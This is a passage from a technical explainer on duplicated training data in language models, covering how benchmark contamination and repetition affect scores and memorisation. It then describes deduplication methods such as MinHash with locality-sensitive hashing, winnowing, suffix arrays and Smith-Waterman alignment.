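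When the researchers then reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, scores fell back to the level of models that had never seen the test. The models had memorised particular solutions, which didn't help them with even slightly different problems. However, models this small solve almost no MATH problems without help, so the experiment might have missed a modest gain in ability.

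Perplexity was much more sensitive to copies of the test in the training data than the number of correct answers was. A single copy was enough to bring nearly every model's loss on the test below 3.594, the lowest value that the researchers' fitted curve allows for clean training data with any amount of computing power. A developer who looked only at correct answers would not have noticed that copy.

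Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found that training a model on duplicates of some test items can also raise its scores on the other items. They gave Olmo 3, an open model whose training data is public, extra training on duplicates of half the puzzles in MuSR, a reasoning test. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the other half, whether the duplicates were exact or "semantic duplicates", which pose essentially the same task in different words.

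The subtraction that Zhang and colleagues used would give an inflation of zero for these results, even though the whole score had risen by 20 points. Researchers need a different test of the same skill to detect such a rise. Spiesberger and colleagues used TrueDetective, on which accuracy stayed flat, but it is a weak check because Olmo 3 was already scoring close to chance on it.

The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. Schaeffer and colleagues mixed plain copies of the test into the early training of models with at most 344 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Spiesberger and colleagues took a finished model with seven billion parameters and trained it on step-by-step solutions written by a stronger model. In a more realistic version, where only about four training items in 10,000 were semantic duplicates, scores on the held-out MuSR puzzles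 still rose by 10 to 11 points. Results also varied between tests. On MBPP, a set of programming exercises, exact copies raised scores by 17 points on exercises the model had seen, compared with 9 points for reworded copies. On the remaining exercises, reworded copies raised scores by 7 points and exact copies by 2.

Searching for matching text finds few semantic duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues collected real examples of such duplicates from Olmo 3's training data and tested the filters that several AI developers have described on them. The best filter caught 6.5% of the duplicates of problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site, and 0.3% of the duplicates of MBPP exercises. Test items labelled unique by n-gram matching may therefore still include many tasks with semantic duplicates in the training data.

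### How repetition leads models to copy their training data

Language models sometimes output long passages of their training data word for word, which can reveal personal information. To measure how much repetition contributes, Lee and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on three versions of C4 and had each generate 100,000 texts without a prompt. They counted a token as copied if it was part of a 50-token sequence that also appeared in the training data. The table shows the share of copied tokens.

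| Training data | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| C4 as published | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| Repeated 50-token passages removed | 0.138% | 0.168% |

Deduplication cut copying roughly tenfold (by a factor of 6 to 14). Removing near-duplicate documents worked nearly as well as removing exact passages, probably because the two methods found much of the same text. Of the documents that near-duplicate matching removed, 77% contained at least one 50-token passage that occurred word for word elsewhere.

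Copying was far more common when the researchers prompted the models. Given the first 32 tokens of a training document that had duplicates, the model trained on the published C4 closely reproduced the next part of the document over 40% of the time. The models trained on deduplicated data copied less, but still copied more from documents that originally had duplicates than from unique ones.

The figures for unprompted text cover only word-for-word copying. If a model reproduced a whole page but changed one word in every 40, none of it would count.

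### Why a middling number of repeats does the most harm

Repetition can also make a model worse at predicting text outside its training data. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained models of different sizes on 100 billion tokens each. In their main experiments, 90% of the tokens came from text that occurred once and 10% from a smaller set of text that they repeated. The test data contained none of the repeated text, so train-test overlap couldn't affect the results.

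Repeating a large amount of text a few times did little harm, as did repeating a tiny amount very many times. The harm was greatest between these extremes. When a model with 800 million parameters was trained on 0.1% of the data 100 times, its loss was nearly as high as that of a model with 340 million. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that in this middle range a model can memorise the repeated text, but uses much of its capacity to do so.

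Repeated training data harmed models' ability to copy text more than their overall performance. The researchers tested whether models could continue a paragraph from *Harry Potter* after seeing it several times in a row, which requires copying earlier text. When repeated text made up only 3% of the training data, at the most harmful number of repeats, models did as badly on this test as models a third their size. Their general loss was only as bad as that of models about 15% smaller.

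Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, revisited the question with models of 34 million to 344 million parameters. They used a corpus of educational web pages whose builders had already removed duplicates, and kept the test documents out of all training data. As before, 10% of the training tokens came from exact copies of whole documents. If T is the total number of training tokens and R the number of times each chosen document appears, the amount of distinct text in the repeated part is

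D = 0.1 × T / R

The main runs used 20 tokens per parameter, or about 6.9 billion tokens for the largest model, of which 690 million were repeated. Those 690 million could be 69 million distinct tokens appearing ten times each, or 690,000 appearing a thousand times each. The amount of harm differs between these two cases, even though repeated text makes up 10% of the corpus in both.

The largest model's loss was highest when about 4.5 million tokens were repeated some 155 times, and the smallest model's when about 50,000 tokens were repeated 1,400 times. Across all model sizes and training lengths, the worst loss was 1.0% to 4.2% higher than without repetition, with a median of 3.1%.

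To express this as wasted computing power, Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted a curve to six training runs without repetition:

L(C) = 2.365 + 664,700 × C^(−0.317)

Here L is the loss, C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and 2.365 is the loss that the curve approaches as C grows. For the largest model, the curve gives a loss of about 2.93 without repetition, while the loss in the worst case of repetition was about 3.01. That is less than 3% higher, but the curve is so flat at this point that a run without repetition would have reached 3.01 with only 67% of the computation. Repetition therefore wasted 33% of the computation for the largest model and 19% for the smallest models.

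These percentages are less certain than the general pattern because the researchers trained only one model for each setting and fitted the curve's three constants to six points. They regard the peak at an intermediate number of repeats as the firm result.

The peak's position is also hard to predict for much larger models. A second formula in the paper gives the most harmful number of repeats for each model size, and it falls to one, meaning no repetition, at about 62 billion parameters. Chudnovsky and colleagues acknowledge that the formula fails for very large models. In their fit, the most harmful amount of repeated text grows in proportion to C^0.93, where C is computing power. This is slightly slower than computing power grows, although they write that it is faster. It is faster than the growth in the total amount of training text.

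Chudnovsky and colleagues confirm the peak that Hernandez and colleagues found, but criticise how they measured it. They consider computing power a more useful unit than lost parameters because developers budget for it. They also object that Hernandez and colleagues trained every model on the same number of tokens, which they say gave the larger models too little training and the smaller ones too much. Their introduction gives this number as 300 billion, but the original paper says 100 billion. Even with 100 billion tokens, the 800-million-parameter model received 125 tokens per parameter, over six times the 20 that Chudnovsky and colleagues use as their standard, so it wasn't short of training by that measure.

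A narrower version of the objection is correct. In the older experiments, small models had far more training per parameter than large ones, so the effects of size and training length are hard to separate. Chudnovsky and colleagues varied the two separately and found that, for a given model size, the number of repeats that did the most harm stayed about the same between a quarter and four times the standard training length.

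They also reproduced the peak in a linear regression with copied data points, so it doesn't depend on the design of language models. A regression that lacks some relevant variables wrongly attributes their effects to the variables it includes. With independent data points, many of these errors cancel out. Copies of one data point all have the same error, so the errors add up. The harm is greatest between two extremes. If only a few data points have copies, they can distort only a small part of the model, and if many data points have two or three copies each, every error has little weight.

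### What carries over from exact copies to near-duplicates

Hernandez, Chudnovsky and their colleagues repeated text exactly, but much of the repetition left in a cleaned web corpus is near-duplicate text. Whether their results apply to near-duplicates depends on the effect.

Near-duplicates cause much of the memorisation that exact duplicates do. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) wrote 100 artificial passages of 100 tokens and inserted each ten times into a different book. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter language model on the books, then tested whether its loss could distinguish these passages from similar unseen ones. They scored the test by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a passage from the training data above an unseen one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

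| Copies of each passage | AUC |
|---|---|
| One | 0.59 |
| Ten, all identical | 0.90 |
| Ten, with 4 tokens replaced in each altered copy | 0.87 |
| Ten, with 32 tokens replaced in each altered copy | 0.68 |

If near-duplicates had not reinforced one another, the values in the last two rows would have been close to 0.59. Removing only exact matches can therefore leave most of the memorisation in place. When the researchers spaced four replacements evenly through each passage, a filter for shared runs of 50 tokens would typically have missed the copies. Near-duplicates like these are common in real corpora. In The Pile, nearly 30% of the repeated sequences they examined also had a near-duplicate with at most four tokens changed.

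This is compatible with Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that memorised solutions were useless for reworded problems. Several slightly different copies of a passage can strengthen a model's memory of it, but remembering a solution doesn't enable a small model to solve a variation of the problem.

The evidence that repetition harms general prediction is less direct. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) examines whether two texts with the same meaning have the same effect on a model. A text's gradient describes how training on that text would change each of the model's parameters. If two texts have gradients that point in nearly the same direction, the model learns nearly the same thing from each.

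The researchers made altered versions of 1,000 web documents by deleting 5% of the words, capitalising every other letter, or translating the text into Chinese, French or German, among other changes. In weaker models, the gradients mostly reflected surface features, so those for a document and its translation could be no more alike than those for two unrelated English documents. In more capable models, the gradients for altered versions were consistently closer to those for their originals than the gradients for unrelated documents were. A translation therefore acts more like a copy as models improve, and the same corpus may contain less new material for a strong model than for a weak one.

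Kazdan and colleagues express this as an effective sample size, with nearly the same formula as for groups of related texts:

n_eff = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

The formula replaces the correlation r with ρ, the similarity between the gradients of two texts with the same meaning. It assumes that the n documents are spread evenly across K distinct meanings. To take two illustrative values of ρ, 1,000 documents with 200 meanings have an effective size of about 667 if ρ is 0.1. If a more capable model had a ρ of 0.5, their effective size would be only about 286.

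They also found that close matches in meaning become more common as a corpus grows. In samples from 190 million documents already cleaned of duplicates, the average similarity between a document and its nearest neighbour followed a steady trend at smaller sample sizes, then rose much faster above ten million documents. In a corpus of machine-written text, the faster rise began at about a tenth of that size.

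However, Kazdan and colleagues used exact copies instead of texts that shared a meaning but differed in wording, because the models they could train were too small to recognise such texts as equivalent. They drew training documents at random from pools of 100,000 to 100 million, so smaller pools produced more repeats. Limited pools did little harm to small models and increasing harm to larger ones. The researchers describe exact copies as a worst case. A translation or a page with a few changed fields still contains something new, so the 33% waste that Chudnovsky and colleagues measured shouldn't be applied to a corpus in which 10% of the text is near-duplicates.

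Lee and colleagues provide more direct evidence because they removed real near-duplicates. Models trained on C4 without its near-duplicate documents predicted Wikipedia pages and news sentences better than models trained on the published C4, despite having 3.9% less training data. This suggests that near-duplicates do some harm even when they are a small part of a corpus. But the experiment compared only full removal with no removal, so it can't show whether near-duplicates do the most harm at an intermediate number of repeats, as exact copies do.

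## Finding the documents and passages worth comparing

A program could find every repeated passage in a collection by aligning each document with every other, but a large collection has far too many pairs. A collection of n documents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a million documents make about 500 billion. The Smith-Waterman algorithm, which finds the best-matching stretches of two texts, compares every word of one with every word of the other, so two 1,000-word documents take a million comparisons. At a billion comparisons a second, aligning all the pairs in a collection of a million documents of that length would take about 16 years, and doubling the collection would quadruple the time.

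Researchers therefore first run a faster search for candidate pairs, then align only those. Later steps can't recover a pair that this search misses, but if it proposes a pair wrongly, alignment will rule it out and only computing time is lost. Developers who delete candidates without aligning them risk deleting texts that don't match.

Exact copies are the easiest to find. A hash function turns a text into a number, and the same text always gives the same number, so sorting the numbers brings identical documents together without comparing the documents in pairs. Programs usually convert the text to lowercase and remove punctuation and extra spaces first so that formatting doesn't hide a match. But a changed date still gives a different number, so near-duplicates need a search that works on smaller pieces of text.

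### An index of shared n-grams

An inverted index lists the documents and positions where each n-gram occurs, much like the index of a book. Smith, Cordell and Dillon, in *Infectious Texts*, used one to find reprinted articles in 41,829 issues of 132 American newspapers from before the Civil War. The scans didn't mark where articles began or ended, so the documents compared were whole issues, and two of them might share only a poem.

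To study how texts spread between newspapers, researchers used a program that broke each issue into overlapping n-grams and discarded those that occurred only once, since these can't link two issues. For each remaining n-gram, the program wrote out every pair of issues that contained it. Sorting this output by pair showed how many n-grams any two issues shared, and in most runs the researchers kept the pairs that shared at least five. They ignored matches within one newspaper, because they were studying spread between newspapers and each paper repeated its own masthead and advertisements.

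Common phrases cause false candidates. Two newspapers that both print "in the final analysis it" are hardly more likely to share an article than two that don't. Common phrases also create the most work, since an n-gram found in m documents generates m(m − 1)/2 pairs. Smith and colleagues therefore ignored every n-gram that generated more than u(u − 1)/2 pairs, where u is a limit they chose. With u = 100, the maximum is 4,950 pairs.

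The table shows how this limit affects average precision, which is 1 if the search ranks all the true matches above everything else. The scores cover passages with at least 1,000 matching characters.

| n-gram length | Limit u | Candidate pairs | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 words | 100 | 71.3 million | 0.42 |
| 4 words | 50 | 18.0 million | 0.28 |
| 5 words | 100 | 15.3 million | 0.47 |
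| 5 words | 50 | 6.4 million | 0.31 |
| 7 words | 100 | 6.0 million | 0.44 |
| 7 words | 50 | 3.6 million | 0.30 |

Even the longest list contains only 8% of the 875 million possible pairs. Halving the limit saved a lot of work. It made the ranking worse for passages of this length but better for passages of at least 10,000 characters. The scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers took their list of true matches from the pairs that these searches had found, so a passage that every search missed doesn't lower any score.

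The best compromise used pairs of longer, less common words about 100 words apart. It reached 0.47 with 7.5 million candidates, half as many as the 5-grams needed. A pair still matches if a scanning error falls between its two words. Any error inside a 5-gram prevents a match, so an ordinary 5-gram index finds nothing in a copy that differs in every fifth word.

A frequency limit can also exclude the most heavily copied passages. The most reprinted text in the newspapers was President Buchanan's inaugural address of 1857, with over 150 reprints. An n-gram that was intact in 150 issues would generate up to about 11,000 pairs, more than twice the maximum for u = 100. The search still found the address, probably because scanning errors had left each n-gram intact in only some of the copies. Clean web text lacks such errors. If each of the 61,036 copies of the wedding advice in C4 were on a different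 page, each of its n-grams would generate nearly 1.9 billion pairs, and any workable limit would exclude them. A search with a frequency limit therefore needs a separate method for very common passages.

### MinHash and locality-sensitive hashing

MinHash estimates the Jaccard similarity of two documents from a short summary of each. *On the resemblance and containment of documents* (Broder, 1997) introduced the method and described its use in grouping over 30 million web pages.

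The two library notices from the start, which differ only in "Monday" and "Friday", show why MinHash works. They have six distinct 3-grams between them and share four. A hash function assigns each of the six an effectively random number, and we record the smallest number for each notice. These two minimums are equal only when the smallest of all six numbers belongs to a shared 3-gram, which has a probability of 4/6, the same as the notices' Jaccard similarity. Repeating this with many hash functions produces a list of minimums for each document, called its signature. The share of positions where two signatures match estimates the documents' similarity. With 64 hash functions, the standard error is 0.05 for a pair whose similarity is 0.8.

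Signatures are quick to compare, but a million of them still make 500 billion pairs. Locality-sensitive hashing (LSH) avoids comparing every pair. It cuts each signature into r bands of b values, called rows, and sorts the documents by each band in turn. Two documents become a candidate pair if they agree on every row of at least one band.

If the similarity is s, the documents agree on one row with probability s and on a whole band with probability s^b. They fail to agree on a given band with probability 1 − s^b, and on all r bands with probability (1 − s^b)^r. The probability that LSH proposes the pair is therefore

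P = 1 − (1 − s^b)^r

In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) searched 298,102 Polish documents from 1800 to 1918 using LSH with 8 bands of 8 rows. A pair at similarity 0.8 matches on any given band with probability 0.8⁸ = 0.168, so it fails to match on all eight with probability 0.832⁸ = 0.23. Kocur defined duplicates as pairs at 0.8 or above, so the search would miss nearly a quarter of the duplicates right at the threshold, but only about 1% of those at 0.9.

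More hash functions make the cut-off sharper. The table compares Kocur's setting with two others.

| Similarity | 8 bands of 8 (64 hashes) | 14 bands of 8 (112 hashes) | 450 bands of 20 (9,000 hashes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.0004 |
| 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| 0.7 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |

Lee and colleagues chose the last setting, with 5-grams, so that they would miss very few pairs above 0.8. They then checked the candidates in two steps. They computed the actual Jaccard similarity, and if it was above 0.8 they also computed the edit similarity:

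edit similarity = 1 − (edit distance) / (length of the longer text)

The edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. They also required the similarity score based on this distance to be above 0.8 before counting a pair as duplicates. Pairs very close to 0.8 included advertisements for parking near two different restaurants, and price comparisons for different procedures at two hospitals.

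The second check, edit similarity, matters because n-grams record word order only over short distances. If the two halves of a 1,000-word page are swapped, only the few 5-grams that cross the join change, so the Jaccard similarity stays at about 0.99. But the edit similarity falls far below 0.8, because one half must be deleted and reinserted. The check therefore rejects texts that only share phrases in a different order, but it also rejects some true copies whose sections have moved.

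Other projects use checks that take less computation. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), which describes a multilingual training corpus, uses the middle setting and accepts a candidate if the similarity estimated from the signatures is at least 0.8. With 112 hashes, the standard error of that estimate is nearly 0.04, so some pairs with a true similarity of 0.75 will pass.

Arakelyan and colleagues ran two programs on 100,000 Armenian documents, both with 14 bands of 8 hashes, to test how much the choice of program matters. The programs made the same decision for 99.2% of the documents, but only 71.9% of the duplicate groups were identical. The median similarity was 0.79 for groups that both programs found, but 0.62 for groups that only one found, which is well below the intended threshold of 0.72. At a similarity of 0.62, LSH still selects about 27% of pairs as candidates, so a program that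 skips the check on actual similarity treats many of these pairs as duplicates.

When a corpus keeps growing, each new document has to be compared with everything already there. *FOLD* (2026) replaces the bands with a search through a network that links documents with similar signatures. With 30 million documents in the corpus, this search still found 94% to 97% of the near-duplicates.

### Why a page's score misses a shared passage

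MinHash estimates the similarity of whole documents, so it fails when two long pages share only a passage. Two pages of 1,000 words that share 200 consecutive words have 196 of 1,796 5-grams in common, a Jaccard similarity of 0.11. If LSH uses 8 bands of 8 hashes each, the probability that this pair becomes a candidate for comparison is less than one in five million. If the pages had 5,000 words each, the similarity would be 0.02.

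Lowering the threshold doesn't solve this, because the score depends on the length of the pages as well as the length of the passage. Two 1,000-word pages that share a 43-word cookie notice also have a similarity of 0.02, so no threshold can accept the long passage on the 5,000-word pages and reject the cookie notice. A search sensitive enough to find either would also return too many candidate pairs. With 64 bands of one row each, LSH would propose 73% of pairs with a similarity of 0.02, and on many websites nearly every pair of pages is at least that similar.

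A document-level search can leave a lot of duplicated text behind. After a MinHash search of his corpus, Kocur removed 418 documents, or 0.225% of the text. He later sampled 2,944 of the remaining documents for a test set and found that 180 of them, about 6%, had at least half their content in the training set.

That second test measured containment, which Broder defines as the share of one document's n-grams that also occur in the other:

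C(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A|

If a 5,000-word page quotes a 200-word post in full, their Jaccard similarity is 0.04, but the containment of the post in the page is 1. But containment doesn't help when both documents are long, and for the two 1,000-word pages it is only 0.20 in either direction.

A more thorough solution is to apply MinHash to every passage, but a page of 1,000 words contains 500,500 passages. Zhang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Duplicate Text Alignment under Weighted Jaccard Similarity*, make this practical by storing passages in blocks. Adding a word to the end of a passage seldom changes its smallest hash value, so many overlapping passages share a minimum and can be stored as one record. The number of records grows only slightly faster than the length of the text. Given a query, their method finds every passage whose estimated similarity is above the threshold. It can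 also give common words less weight. When sentences are compared as sets of single words, "I read about Einstein in a book" has a Jaccard similarity of 4/9 both to "I studied Einstein through a book" and to "I roamed about in a castle". If words like "in" and "about" get almost no weight, the first similarity is about 0.5 and the second is close to zero.

### Winnowing

An n-gram index can find short passages in long pages, but an index of every n-gram may be larger than the corpus. Storing only some of the n-gram hashes makes the index smaller. Keeping every tenth hash doesn't work, because one extra word at the start of a copy shifts all the positions. Keeping only hashes divisible by a number such as 50 avoids this problem, but a long stretch of text may contain none.

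*Winnowing* (Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, 2003) selects some of a text's hashes to serve as its fingerprints. The method hashes every run of k words or characters, slides a window of w consecutive hashes along the text, and keeps the smallest hash in each window, or the rightmost one if there is a tie. In the paper's example, w is 4 and the text has seventeen hashes, beginning with 77, 74, 42, 17, 98, 50 and 17. The first window contains the first four, so the method keeps 17. The same 17 is still the smallest hash in the next two windows, so they add nothing. The fourth window contains both 17s, so the method also keeps the second one. Over the whole text, it keeps five hashes, 17, 17, 8, 39 and 17, along with their positions.

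If two texts share a run of at least k + w − 1 words, winnowing guarantees that they have a fingerprint in common. A run of that length contains w consecutive k-grams, whose hashes fill one window. Winnowing selects a hash from each window based only on the hashes in it, so it selects the same hash in both texts. On random data, it keeps about 2/(w + 1) of the hashes.

Schleimer and colleagues tested winnowing on 500,000 web pages, hashing every 50-character substring (k = 50) and selecting fingerprints from windows of 100 consecutive hashes (w = 100). Winnowing kept 1.99% of the hashes and guaranteed a match for any shared run of 149 characters. Keeping only the hashes divisible by 50 produced an index of almost the same size, but left one stretch of nearly 30,000 characters without a fingerprint. Such gaps can occur because long repetitive strings on the web, such as rows of zeros, have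 very few distinct hashes, and none of these may be divisible by 50.

The guarantee covers only runs that match exactly. *FindMyText* (Olsen, Lison and colleagues, 2026) uses k = 4 words and w = 6, so any shared run of nine words yields a common fingerprint. If a copy differs in every ninth word, the longest matching run is eight words, so the two texts share fingerprints only by chance.

Unrelated texts also share fingerprints when the n-grams are this short. Schleimer and colleagues found that the most common strings on their web pages came from language menus, legal disclaimers and repeated program code. Their plagiarism service, MOSS, lets a teacher register text that students are supposed to copy, and then discards any matches to that text.

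Olsen and colleagues found that two texts on the same subject may share many fingerprints without sharing a passage. For each of three corpora, they built 1,000 pairs that shared about half a page, with small edits and unrelated text around it. They built another 1,000 pairs by reordering and paraphrasing a document until no long shared passage was left. On scientific papers, the number of shared fingerprints gave an AUC of 0.335, worse than guessing, because the reworked papers often shared more fingerprints than the pairs with a shared passage.

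They then counted only chains of at least five fingerprints that occurred close together and with nearly the same spacing in both texts, which raised the AUC to 0.991. Smith-Waterman scores had determined which pairs counted as matches, and the test contained no borderline pairs, so the result shows that chains are a good substitute for alignment in clear cases.

### Suffix arrays

A suffix array finds every exactly repeated string of any length, wherever it starts. A suffix is the part of a text from some position to the end. "Banana" has six:

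| Starting position | Suffix |
|---|---|
| 1 | banana |
| 2 | anana |
| 3 | nana |
| 4 | ana |
| 5 | na |
| 6 | a |

The suffixes of "banana" in alphabetical order are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". The suffix array lists their starting positions: 6, 4, 2, 1, 5, 3. Sorting puts suffixes with the same beginning next to each other. The neighbours "ana" and "anana" share their first three letters, so "ana" occurs at positions 4 and 2. Likewise, "na" and "nana" share their first two letters, so "na" occurs at positions 5 and 3.

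To search a corpus, a program joins all the documents into one long text, builds the array and reads through it once, noting neighbouring entries that share a long enough beginning. It doesn't need to list pairs of documents. The 61,036 copies of the wedding advice sit next to each other in the array, so this method handles well the very common passages that an n-gram index has to ignore.

The array also makes it quick to look up a phrase. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the time needed grows with the length of the phrase multiplied by the logarithm of the length of the corpus. Searching a text of a trillion characters takes about 40 steps, each comparing the phrase with one suffix.

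Lee and colleagues set the minimum match length at 50 tokens. Matches shorter than 10 tokens were very common in their corpora. They read a sample of 25-token matches and found no false positives, then doubled that length to be safe. Building the suffix array for C4's 350 gigabytes of text took just under 12 hours on a machine with 96 processor cores. The array filled 1.5 terabytes, and finding and removing the repeats took less than another hour.

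A suffix array's main weakness is that it finds only exact matches. It would miss a 90-token advertisement with a different city name in the middle, because neither half reaches 50 tokens. MinHash finds such templates easily if they make up most of the page.

Corpus size is another problem. *Olmo 3*'s developers divided 9.8 billion documents into 56 parts and built a separate array for each. If they assigned documents at random, two documents that shared a passage had only a 1 in 56 chance of being in the same part. Wang and colleagues avoid this by cutting documents at natural boundaries, such as line breaks, and counting the hashes of the pieces across the whole corpus. This method finds repeats only if the copies break in the same places.

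### How the Beam pipeline combines these methods

Large projects usually run the search that needs the least compute first, so that the more demanding ones have less text to process. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such a pipeline for an open-weight language model trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Reflection first removes exact copies by hashing. It then uses MinHash and LSH to find candidate groups and pairs of near-duplicates, and computes the token edit distance for each candidate pair. If a pair is similar enough, the pipeline removes the lower-ranked document, based on source and quality.

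Reflection designed the pipeline to run often and miss few duplicates, accepting some false positives in return. Edit distance is slow to compute for long texts, and a group of thousands of similar pages contains millions of pairs, so in some of these cases the pipeline skips the full edit-distance check and removes documents by rank alone. The riskiest deletions are therefore in very long documents, where a false match removes the most text, and in large groups of templated pages, where false matches happen most often.

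Because these steps compare whole documents, they don't remove a passage shared by two otherwise different pages. Reflection uses a different method to keep test questions out of the training data, where even a short match inside a long page matters. It removes a training document if the document contains 30% or more of a test item's distinct 13-grams. A 113-token question has 101 13-grams, so a page that repeats 43 consecutive tokens of it is removed, however long the page is. If a 10,000-token page contained the entire question, their Jaccard similarity would be only 0.01.

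## Aligning two texts with the Smith-Waterman algorithm

A candidate pair is two documents that may share a passage. Before anyone can count or delete the passage, a program has to find where it starts and ends in each document, even if the copies differ in places. Local alignment does this by pairing the best-matching stretches of the two texts, allowing small differences and ignoring the rest. The usual method is the Smith-Waterman algorithm, from molecular biology. *Identification of Common Molecular Subsequences* (Smith and Waterman, 1981) introduced it to find related stretches in long molecules that might have little else in common.

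### Filling in the score matrix

The algorithm takes two sequences, here the words of two texts, and a set of scores. Aligning two identical words adds points. Aligning two different words subtracts points, as does leaving a word without a partner in the other text, which is called a gap. *Discovering Similar Passages within Large Text Documents* (Glinos, 2014) uses 2 for a match, −1 for a mismatch and −1 for each word in a gap, as does the example below.

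The program fills in a table, the score matrix, with a row for each word of text A and a column for each word of text B. The cell in row i and column j holds the best score of any alignment that ends at word i of A and word j of B:

H(i, j) = max { 0, H(i−1, j−1) + s(aᵢ, bⱼ), H(i−1, j) − g, H(i, j−1) − g }

Here s is the score for pairing the two words and g is the gap penalty. Pairing the words adds s to the score diagonally above and to the left. Leaving the word from A unpaired subtracts g from the score directly above, and leaving the word from B unpaired subtracts g from the score to the left. If all three results are negative, the cell gets 0, and any later alignment starts over from there. An extra row and column of zeros at the edges provides starting values for the first words.

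Suppose A is "The library closes at six" and B is "The library now closes at six". Bold type marks the best alignment.

| | | the | library | now | closes | at | six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0 | **2** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| library | 0 | 1 | **4** | **3** | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| closes | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | **5** | 4 | 3 |
| at | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | **7** | 6 |
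| six | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 | **9** |

In the cell where "closes" meets "closes", the diagonal option gives 3 + 2 = 5. Coming from above gives 2 − 1 = 1, and coming from the left gives 3 − 1 = 2. The largest is 5.

To read off the alignment, the program finds the largest number in the table and works backwards through the cells that produced it until it reaches a zero. This step is the traceback. Here it starts at 9 and passes through 7, 5, 3, 4 and 2. Every step is diagonal except the one between 3 and 4, which runs sideways because "now" has no partner:

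| the | library | – | closes | at | six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | library | now | closes | at | six |

Five matches add 10 points and the gap subtracts 1, which gives the score of 9. The alignment span in each text runs from the first aligned character to the last. The span in B therefore includes "now", although that word matches nothing in A.

### How local alignment differs from global alignment

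The older Needleman-Wunsch algorithm (1970) produces a global alignment, which covers the whole of both sequences. It uses nearly the same recurrence but without the zero, so scores can fall below zero and every unmatched word lowers the total. *Using Local Alignments for Relation Recognition* (Katrenko, Adriaans and van Someren, 2010) compares the two methods on the letter sequences "abacde" and "ace", with the same scores as above. The global alignment has three matches and three gaps, for a score of 3. The best local alignment leaves out the opening "ab", pairs "acde" with "ace" and scores 5.

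The difference is much larger for web pages. If 20 unrelated words came before each library notice, a global alignment would reach the notice with a score of −20 and finish it at −11. With the zero in place, the score is still 0 when the notice begins and reaches 9 as before. After the notice, the score falls by one for each pair of unrelated words, so 9 remains the highest score in the table and marks where the shared text ends.

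The algorithm works only if unrelated text doesn't gain points on average. Smith and Waterman scored a match at 1 and a mismatch at −1/3, which average zero for random sequences of four equally common letters, where one pair in four matches. Unrelated words match much less often. Even if one random pair in 50 matched, scoring 2 for a match and −1 for a mismatch would average −0.94.

### What a gap should cost

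Charging the same amount for every skipped word makes long insertions very expensive, although an editor who adds a ten-word clause has made one change and not ten. Many programs therefore use affine gap costs, with one charge to open a gap and a smaller one for each further unit. A gap of k units costs

o + e × (k − 1)

where o is the charge for opening the gap and e the charge for extending it. The example in the 1981 paper already had this form, with a cost of 1 + k/3.

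In *Detecting and Modeling Local Text Reuse*, Smith, Cordell and colleagues (2014) aligned bills from the US Congress character by character. They scored 2 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, and subtracted 5 for opening a gap and 0.5 for each character that extended it. The Affordable Care Act shares much of its wording on breaks for nursing mothers with a separate bill of 2009, but a sentence about pay in the Act has the extra phrase "receiving reasonable break time under paragraph 1", which takes up 50 characters with its space. This gap subtracts 5 + 0.5 × 49 = 29.5 points. The next 40 characters match and add 80, so the alignment continues across the insertion. With a flat penalty of 5 per character, the gap would have subtracted 250 points, and the alignment would have needed 125 matching characters after the gap to make up for it. The smaller penalty keeps the two halves of the passage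 together, but it also puts the extra phrase inside the aligned span, so deleting the whole span would remove it.

The recurrence in the 1981 paper allows any gap cost, but each cell must then consider gaps of every possible length. For two sequences of n units, the work grows with n³. Waterman and Eggert (1987), in *A New Algorithm for Best Subsequence Alignments with Application to tRNA-rRNA Comparisons*, describe a shortcut for affine costs that Gotoh had found in 1982. The program keeps two more tables, E and F, for alignments that end in a gap:

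E(i, j) = max { H(i, j−1) − o, E(i, j−1) − e }

F(i, j) = max { H(i−1, j) − o, F(i−1, j) − e }

H(i, j) = max { 0, H(i−1, j−1) + s(aᵢ, bⱼ), E(i, j), F(i, j) }

The program can now score each cell from its immediate neighbours alone, because a gap is either new or one unit longer than a gap it has already scored. The running time is proportional to the number of cells, which is the product of the two texts' lengths, so doubling the length of both texts quadruples the running time.

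### Characters or words

The algorithm can align words or single characters, and Wijffels (2023) offers both in *text.alignment*, a package for the statistical language R. Aligning words takes much less computation. Two documents of 5,000 words each need a matrix of 25 million cells when aligned by word, but 900 million when aligned by character, assuming six characters per word including the space. However, word alignment treats a word with one wrong letter as a complete mismatch unless the program has a special rule for such cases.

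The text of scanned newspapers contains many wrong letters. Smith and colleagues, who used an index of shared n-grams to find likely pairs of newspaper issues, give an example from 1847 in which two papers printed the same temperance story. In it, a Mr Singleton threatens to give a scoundrel "law to his hearts content". In the scan of one paper, "content the" became "coii ent fhe" and "singleton" became "single on". In the other, "give" became "ffive", "law" became "inw" and "backward" became "bick ward". The printed wording also differed, as the second paper left out "Mr." and used "backward" instead of "backwards".

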